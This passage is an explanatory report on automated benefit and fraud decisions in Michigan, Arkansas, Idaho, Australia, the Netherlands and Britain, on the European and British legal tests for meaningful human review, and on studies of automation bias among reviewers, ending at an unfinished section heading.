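Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. For nearly two years, the system could detect a suspected overpayment and find that the claimant had committed fraud. Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the procedure in his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*.

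A fraud case began with a discrepancy, for example between the wages an employer had reported and what the claimant had told the agency. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. It recorded intentional fraud if the claimant didn't reply or gave certain answers, even if the claimant indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. Intent separates fraud from a mistake, but the agency's rules, which it called logic trees, had no step for determining what a person intended.

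MiDAS usually made these findings at night. It then sent notices, and if the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded repayment and could later intercept tax refunds. The penalty alone could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose name is on the federal lawsuit, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties because she hadn't answered a questionnaire in her online account. She was no longer claiming benefits by then, and she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.

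Staff could carry out every stage by hand except generating the questionnaire. For each change of stage, the file listed either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant the software had made it. In Kristen Mendyk's file, an employee had opened the cases, but the software moved them from awaiting a decision to closed within several seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decisions. Lawson found it curious that the witness hadn't addressed the batch entries.

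Michelle Davison's file looks far more like human review, because employees' names appear beside all but one of the entries. She also lost because she hadn't answered a questionnaire, which the agency had sent to an address where she says she no longer lived. She later appealed and won. Employees who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software. Lawson was deciding only whether the plaintiffs could sue, and the names made little difference to that question in his view, because the rules required a finding of fraud whoever applied them.

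The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended instead that the system propose a decision and an examiner review it. If the examiner disagreed, the case would go to a manager for approval. An examiner would have reviewed every case under this design, but would have found it easier to agree with the system than to overrule it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

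Some of the warnings came from inside the agency. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded". It isn't clear which director he told. Staff later warned Sharon Moffett-Massey, then the director, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015.

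The following month the US Labor Department told her that every fraud finding needs a complete investigation, and that an automated system may not make the finding. She replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. In November the department formally concluded that Michigan had broken the federal rules.

### 93 percent, 85 percent and 44 percent

The 93 percent error rate usually quoted for MiDAS comes from the first part of the state's re-examination. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), a union newspaper, the agency and the Labor Department reviewed 22,427 fraud findings and decided that 20,965 of the cases weren't fraud. A case summary published with the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) attributes the review to Michigan's Auditor General. The Associated Press (2017) describes it as a state review that a congressman requested,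 which fits the union newspaper's account better.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review of fraud cases in August 2017. Its final figures, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first group reviewed | 22,427 | 93% |
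| Computer only, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the first group is part of the second, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the remaining computer-only findings. The fair comparison is therefore between 85 percent and 44 percent, and the common comparison between 93 percent and 44 percent overstates the gap.

Even the smaller gap doesn't measure how much an investigator improves a decision, because the agency didn't refer cases at random. The second set also involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Claimants who could be reached probably differed from those who never saw the questionnaire, whose silence MiDAS treated as fraud. Contacting claimants may be one of the useful things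 a human reviewer does, but the figures can't separate its effect from those differences between claimants.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency withdrew 44 percent of these findings even though an employee had been involved in each case, which is alarming in its own right. The agency explained the reversals in an interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then it had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5 percent of them.

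In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had taken the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. These made up about a third of all the cases reviewed up to then. Khadija Cole, another plaintiff in the federal suit, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. Few people who move in and out of work earn the same amount every week for three months. But the policy itself was wrong, so an employee who followed it would have accepted the figure.

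Another 15 percent of the reversals came after claimants gave new information. Some of them might have given it the first time if someone had managed to reach them.

The agency said that in most of the reversals in the final count, people had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended to commit fraud. So the "error rate" mostly measures how often the agency wrongly accused people of fraud and penalized them for it. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions, though it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. It said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

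### What the Michigan lawsuits settled

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced an agreement that settled an early federal suit and required the agency to stop making automatic fraud findings. Michigan then passed a law against fraud findings based *solely* on computer-identified discrepancies. The word "solely" leaves the same gap as in Nebraska's insurance law, because an employee could apply the logic tree by hand.

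Grant Bauserman brought the main case in the state courts. The agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund and only then reviewed his information and voided its finding. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people in his position can claim damages from the state for a violation of due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes someone's property, though they still had to prove the violation. The state settled for $20 million, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

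Cahoo's federal case was less successful. In 2019 the appeals court let her pursue a due process claim alleging that MiDAS cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. By the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that none had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had sent them notices and waited months or years before collecting. The court therefore granted two supervisors qualified immunity, which protects officials who haven't broken clearly established law. It didn't decide whether the notices were constitutional, and automatic decision-making was no longer an issue in the appeal.

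The courts in both cases dealt with notice, the chance to object and compensation, but neither case established a constitutional right to a human decision-maker. The Labor Department stated most clearly that a person must make the finding.

### Home care by formula

Arkansas and Idaho kept people in the process but no longer let them decide the result. In Arkansas, state nurses used to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled or elderly Medicaid recipient would receive. In 2016 the state replaced their discretion with a formula that groups recipients by their diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs. A person still had to ask the questions but no longer chose the hours. The formula limited most people to fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), whereas the earlier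 programs had allowed up to 48 or 56.

Seven recipients sued in January 2017, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. They alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from reducing their hours. In Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, the plaintiffs' lawyers say that the official in charge and his senior staff testified that they couldn't explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.

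In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the formula altogether, which affected about 8,000 people. The Associated Press (2018) reported that he ruled this way because the department hadn't given the public adequate notice before adopting it. A state could satisfy that ruling by giving adequate notice and then adopting the same formula.

Arkansas couldn't go back to letting nurses decide, because CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, had approved the program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. A CMS official wrote that the state "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", and that CMS would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Consistency between nurses is a reasonable aim, but CMS later treated professional judgment as a safeguard when it told Medicare Advantage plans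 not to let an algorithm replace consideration of each patient's circumstances. In the Arkansas program, it had treated that judgment as a defect.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong* describes Idaho's system in detail. The case concerns adults with developmental disabilities who could live in an institution at Medicaid's expense but choose to live in the community. An assessor visits each person, talks to a relative or guardian, examines the medical records and fills in a form about six pages long. The assessor then enters the answers into software that calculates a yearly budget.

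The calculation starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. The software exported the total straight into a notice to her. The assessor could choose between "assistance" and "total support" for using the toilet, but couldn't say that this person needed more money than the answers added up to.

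The people who handled a case later could not easily correct a bad budget either. A care manager had to keep the service plan within the budget. A hearing officer could send a plan back for reconsideration but could not change the budget. A separate appeal against the budget started with a program manager, who could raise the budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it.

Idaho had earlier allowed a person to reconsider the software's figure, and 62 percent of budgets went up after reconsideration. The state then abolished that step. Like an overturn rate, this percentage may overstate how often the tool was wrong, but it shows that reviewers often used their power to depart from the formula.

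There were good reasons to doubt the formula. The state discarded all but 733 of its 3,512 records, mainly because of errors and missing data. State officials estimated that the tool gave as many as 10 or 15 percent of participants too little. The state replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Judge Lynn Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics", and the same objection applies to a predicted nursing stay.

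The judge in *K.W. v. Armstrong* held that Idaho "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*) and ordered substantial new safeguards. A 2016 settlement required a new system. The ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state still hadn't put a fair one in place when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process.

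In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) examined 31 lawsuits and reports of harm in the United States. They concluded that courts often stopped state systems sooner than private insurers' tools. This is plausible, because the Constitution gives people rights against a state agency that they don't have against an insurer, but the evidence is thin. Only 12 of the 31 entries are lawsuits, and two of the insurance suits appear twice. Idaho also shows that replacing a system can take a long time after a court intervenes.

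### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income in the same way that Michigan averaged quarterly wages. From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported to the benefits office with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it could divide the annual figure evenly among the fortnights of the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those spent on benefits.

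Before Robodebt, an income mismatch was a reason for a compliance officer to investigate, if necessary by getting payslips or asking the employer. Under Robodebt, the agency largely removed that step and told claimants to explain the difference themselves, often years later. If they couldn't explain it or didn't reply, the agency could use their averaged income to calculate a debt.

Complaints, press reports and tribunal decisions exposed the problem within months of the full launch in 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on it in 2017. The government made changes but kept averaging until late 2019, when it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. In its order, the Federal Court declared that the information before the decision-maker couldn't support the conclusion that she owed a debt. Human review of the averaged figure, however careful, would not have provided a better basis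 for the debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned about income averaging before the scheme began. More than 400,000 people had received unlawful debts. The Commission recommended clear legal rules for automated decisions, plain-language explanations of them, and a body to audit them.

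### Does an Australian decision need a mental process?

The 2018 tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* raised this question. A tax officer had entered information in a template, and the computer produced a letter. The letter appeared to say that the tax office would waive the remaining interest if Mr. Pintarich paid a lump sum of more than A$800,000 by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office then told him that it had never made that decision.

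Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They said a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer hadn't made up his mind to cancel the interest, so there was no decision. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to recognize that agencies increasingly decide things through automated systems, and that a person who receives an official letter should be able to rely on it.

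In this case, the majority's rule worked against the individual by allowing an agency to disown its own letter. The rule could protect claimants in other cases, since an automatic refusal might not be a valid decision. But legislation can override it. Australian social security law lets officials arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the officials' own, even if no one has considered the individual's circumstances.

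In April 2022, Australia's Parliament changed the rules for cancelling the payments of job seekers who hadn't met their obligations. Cancellation had been automatic under the old law. The new law gave officials a choice, so they had to consider each case before cancelling. The departments didn't update the computer system to match, and it went on cancelling payments until July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 people had been affected.

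This case differs from Robodebt because some of the 964 people may well have missed their obligations. Even a perfectly accurate program would have broken the law, because the law now required an additional question to be considered and the program had no way to consider it. Checking a sample of the cancellations for factual mistakes might not have revealed this problem, so somebody had to compare the software with the new statute.

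### Dutch officials who didn't know the reason

Dutch parents receive a government allowance toward the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax administration used a risk model to score applications and sent those with the highest scores to an official for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received no information about why the score was high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the administration used applicants' nationality unlawfully, including as an indicator in the model.

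The official could read the file, ask for documents and, at least in principle, clear the family, but she couldn't test the suspicion. An official who knows that the childcare hours look too high can check them and close the case. With only a "high risk" label, she has to check everything, and any missing receipt may seem to confirm the suspicion.

Keeping the software's reason from a reviewer can be a good idea if the reviewer also doesn't know what the tool recommended, because then they can't simply copy it. But the Dutch officials knew that the tool had flagged the family and had no way to judge whether the flag was justified, which is probably worse than knowing either everything or nothing.

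The model was only part of the affair. In one of the best-known episodes, officials themselves singled out a childminding agency they suspected of fraud in 2014 and stopped the allowances of hundreds of its clients. The administration and the highest administrative court also read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's allowance for small faults, such as failing to prove that they had paid their own share of the cost. An official who fully understood a case could therefore still feel bound to demand tens of thousands of euros. The court abandoned that reading of the law only in October 2019.

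Parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament had pursued the matter for years before a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The report found that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all failed the parents. The government resigned the next month.

### "A person always decides" in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are loans for people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. The department says that a member of staff always makes the final decision. The National Audit Office, which audits the department, did not disprove this, but it reported in 2023 that the department had only a limited ability to test whether the model treated some groups unfairly.

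The department's analysis, released in late 2024 after a freedom of information request, found that the model selected people for investigation at different rates according to age, disability, relationship status and nationality. The department considered it reasonable to continue using it. As with the insurers' statements about denials, the department's assurance about who refuses a claim can be accurate alongside this finding, because the analysis examined who is investigated and may have to wait for money.

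Even when human review works, it can also burden claimants. According to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024, about two thirds of the housing benefit claims flagged as high risk turned out to be correct. Local council staff had cleared these claims, so they evidently weren't just accepting the flags, but the claimants still had to go through the check.

In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country permanently. Child benefit normally stops after eight weeks abroad. But the records were incomplete: if a family flew out of Belfast, returned through Dublin and drove home across the border, the British data would show a departure but no return. Reporters in Northern Ireland found such cases that autumn.

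HMRC apologized, restored payments to families who were still entitled, and said it would give people a month to reply before it stopped their money. Thousands of these families had been living in Britain throughout. During a trial of the scheme, HMRC had compared the travel data with payroll records, which would show that a parent was still working in the country. It dropped that comparison for the full launch and brought it back after the complaints. Staff who saw only the travel record would have had little reason to doubt it, even though HMRC held payroll records that could have corrected it.

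## When does human involvement count as real in European and British law?

European data protection law treats a decision differently when no person really takes part in it. The law applies to the Dutch tax administration, and a British version applies to HMRC. Courts and regulators have had to work out how much a person must do to count as taking part, mostly in disputes about loans and ride-hailing drivers rather than benefits.

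### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a benefit. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a ban that applies even if the person never objects.

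The ban has three exceptions. An organization may fully automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Even within an exception, an organization may base an automated decision on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A benefit office can therefore automate its refusals if the legislature has properly authorized it, but a private health insurer usually can't rely on its contract with the patient alone.

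An organization can't avoid the ban on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee sign every output, according to joint guidelines that the European data protection authorities revised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count. According to a passage that Zwenne (2022) quotes in Dutch lecture slides, a decision falls outside the ban if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account before deciding.

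The requirement to consider other factors is demanding, because a doctor who sees only the information the software has already compared can't meet it, however much authority she has. But the guidelines don't specify how long a review should take, and they don't bind the courts.

### A score can be the decision

A German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what it knew. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also said its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

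In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A court in Wiesbaden had asked about scores produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, so the decision was solely automated. The score also significantly affected OQ, who had been refused a loan, because according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

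The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This reasoning makes the bank's employee much less important. The judges didn't examine what she read or how long she spent on the application. Once the score had a "determining role" in the refusal, Article 22 applied to it even though she was involved.

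Suppose a city hires a company to score applications for housing benefit. The company marks 100 applications as high risk, and city officials refuse 97 of them. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the scoring is probably an automated decision, even if the city says an official decides every case. The scoring would then have to fall under one of the three exceptions, most likely the one for decisions authorized by law. The CJEU said such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the decision. Applicants could also ask the company for meaningful information about how the scoring works.

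The answer is less clear if the officials refuse only 70 of the 100, because the judges gave no percentage. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that the officials relied on the score, since an official who reads every file and finds good grounds for 97 refusals has the same record as one who refuses those 97 without reading anything. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had suggested a better test four years earlier. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers both routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

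The judgment also leaves open what happens when an agency does its own scoring. The gap that worried the judges arose because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organizations, whereas an agency that uses its own model can be required to explain that model. The broad meaning of "decision" might still cover the agency's score, but the agency would have an argument that SCHUFA didn't have.

A fraud flag raises a further difficulty because it usually leads to an investigation, not directly to a refusal. A two-week delay for checks could make a family without savings miss the rent, though it may only be a nuisance to a family that has some. The judges didn't decide when such a delay is serious enough to count.

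The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so a court with different evidence about a benefit office could reach a different result. OQ's case then went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides an exception (Michalsons).

### What Uber couldn't show

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked closely at what Uber's human reviewers did. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to know why. Uber said its software only detected signs of fraud and people made the decisions. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, two members of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company closed an account.

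When Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts, the first court accepted that people were involved in the decisions. The appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers assisted the drivers. The closures therefore counted as solely automated.

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that staff in Kraków investigated every case by hand after the software flagged it, but nobody at the company had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

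Not every review requires a conversation, since a benefit official may find everything she needs in the file. In the Uber cases, though, a conversation was an obvious way for staff to get information the software lacked. Uber needed evidence that its review procedure sometimes changed the result, but it only described the procedure. Cigna's public defense of PxDx also lacks this kind of evidence.

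The court issued three rulings that day, one of them against the ride-hailing company Ola. Ola's drivers had asked about the allocation of journeys, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". According to the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information in the three cases.

The rulings entitled the drivers to information but did not restore their accounts. Uber had to disclose the factors behind its decisions and their relative weight, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, published by the drivers' union ADCU. A court ordered the penalties in October 2023 after finding that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases. A benefit claimant who won on the same ground might likewise get an explanation but still have to challenge the refusal.

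### From legal test to daily work

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Its earlier draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on the European guidelines, research, court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff. The guidance covers reviewers, technology design, the review process and the organization's governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. A reviewer who saw only the travel records in the British child benefit case couldn't have met this requirement.

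The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data, goes further in one respect. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) treats human oversight as "meaningful" only if active involvement improves the quality of decisions. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the organization to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to add safeguards to match. The EDPS doesn't present this advice as an interpretation of the law, but it resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA.

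The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these ideas into working conditions. The institutions can use it to assess themselves, though it isn't a formal test of compliance. The most relevant items are:

- The job description says explicitly that the reviewer may override the system.
- Reviewers can stop the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisal.
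- Each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift.
- More than one person independently checks decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights.
- The organization records and analyzes every override, and audits a sample of the decision logs.
- It plants errors to see whether reviewers notice them, and periodically has them decide cases without the system's help.

The workload limit deals with time, which the 2018 guidelines leave out, although the EDPS doesn't propose a number. The EDPS also warns organizations against using a system that needs frequent human correction. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that an agency's whole process is sound, since the reviewers may be conscientious and the software bad.

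### Britain's 2025 Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The new articles took effect on February 5, 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

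The Act puts the regulators' old distinction into statute but doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A minister can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of cases. A government could use this power to strengthen the test for benefit decisions or to protect a weak form of review.

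The Act permits far more automation than Article 22 does. An organization may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it has a lawful basis for using the data, tells people about the decision, and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

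Stricter rules still apply to decisions based even partly on health data or other sensitive categories. The organization needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. A council could therefore automate a housing benefit decision based on rent and income more easily than the government could automate a disability claim based on medical reports. The government may still be able to automate the disability decision, because British law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 1998. Insurers may also be able to automate decisions that use sensitive data, since British data protection law treats some insurance purposes as a substantial public interest.

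The most detailed British test is still a draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

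These criteria apply to every decision, so checking a sample doesn't make the unchecked decisions human ones. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, so even a good appeal process doesn't make an automatic refusal a human decision. Someone who only designs the system or enters the data doesn't count as human involvement. Idaho's assessors, whose software set the budget, probably wouldn't have counted either.

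The training requirement could be hard to meet, because knowing when a prediction tool is unreliable requires information that its vendor may not share and that medical training doesn't supply.

The draft is less clear about simple rules. The ICO says software may not be making a decision when it only applies a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. An insurer with a list of accepted diagnoses could argue that its experts made the decision when they wrote the list. That argument seems weak, because judging whether a patient needed treatment involves evaluating the patient, and accepting a card involves no similar evaluation. The ICO's *What is ADM?* also says a system can come under the rules without using AI or a complex algorithm. But the draft doesn't say when a benefit formula stops being a preset rule and becomes an evaluation.

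The consultation closed in May 2026. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expects the final guidance later this year, followed by a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO, in its work on recruitment, found that tools described as "decision support" often had no meaningful human involvement.

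### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

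Neither article generally requires a person to decide each case. An agency could give its staff a well-designed interface, a clear override button and proper training, and still let the system issue refusals by itself. Article 22 of the GDPR determines whether the agency may do that.

The Act's high-risk list covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. For private health insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing. AI that sets a customer's premium is therefore on the list, but AI that recommends refusing her MRI scan may not be, unless the insurer is acting for a public authority. The second use could easily matter more to the patient. The Act also isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so many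 simple screening tools probably fall outside it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organizations may fully automate decisions. The contract exception would then apply even if a person could have made the decision. This would make automation easier for private companies but would make less difference to benefit offices, which rely mainly on laws that authorize automated decisions. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so disputes about token reviewers would continue. The existing article applies unless the European Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

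### One signature on two continents

In the earlier example, the doctor signed a proposed denial after seeing only two codes. The decision was probably solely automated under European law, because she didn't consider all the relevant data. It also didn't meet the requirement in a law like California's SB 1120 that a qualified person decide after considering the patient's history.

The two insurers have different options for fixing the problem. The European insurer could give the doctor the file and the time to read it. Or it could remove her from the process, obtain the patient's explicit consent to an automatic decision, and provide a human review on request. That would at least be more honest than having her sign, though it would help only patients who ask for a review. The Californian insurer can't remove the doctor, because only a licensed professional may issue the denial.

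European law sets fewer requirements for who the reviewer is. A review by a benefit official without a medical license can count as human involvement if she is competent to judge the case. Her involvement then removes the special protections of Article 22, including the right to ask for another person to review the decision. Organizations, like American insurers, therefore have a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do.

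The GDPR requires organizations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, and in the Amsterdam case this put the burden of proof on Uber. The drivers didn't have to prove that the staff in Kraków had ignored their files, whereas the patients suing Cigna in California have to prove what the doctors did.

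## Do people correct an algorithm's mistakes when they review its output?

Laws that require human review assume that a competent person who can overrule the software will catch its mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) checks that assumption against research on how people use algorithmic advice. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and papers on particular tools from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasize the official's discretion to disagree, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

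Green concluded that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because reviewers are bad at telling good recommendations from bad ones. American judges, for example, often overrode a risk tool's advice to release a defendant before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

He also argues that a promise of human review can make a faulty tool seem acceptable. Legislators who doubt that a tool is accurate enough for benefit decisions may drop their objection if the agency promises that an official will check every result. If the official can't spot the errors, the tool is as dangerous as before, but the official can now be blamed for them. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent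 of the time.

Before agencies adopt a tool, Green wants them to show evidence that it suits the decision and that their staff can oversee it. The public would then have to approve the plan. He doesn't propose removing the reviewers and relying on the algorithm alone. A reviewer who catches a third of the mistakes still helps the claimants whose cases are corrected, so it matters how many mistakes people catch and under what conditions.

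### Doctors who received wrong advice

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them a suggestion for each one, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

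| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The researchers made up the product and chose its error rate, so the percentages don't predict what happens in a clinic. However, the radiologists could see the whole image, while a doctor who sees only two billing codes has less information to work with.

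Newer trials use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, registered under Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Trust or Verify?*, in which physicians trained in AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o but did not have to. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those 22 physicians scored about 73 percent on average, compared with about 85 percent for the 22 whose recommendations were unaltered.

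In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

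In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the model's sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so the cases may also have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that when an insurer's software cites a coverage policy beside each proposed denial, the citation could make a wrong denial harder to reject, even for a reviewer who reads the citation.

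### Professionals who knew the tool discriminated

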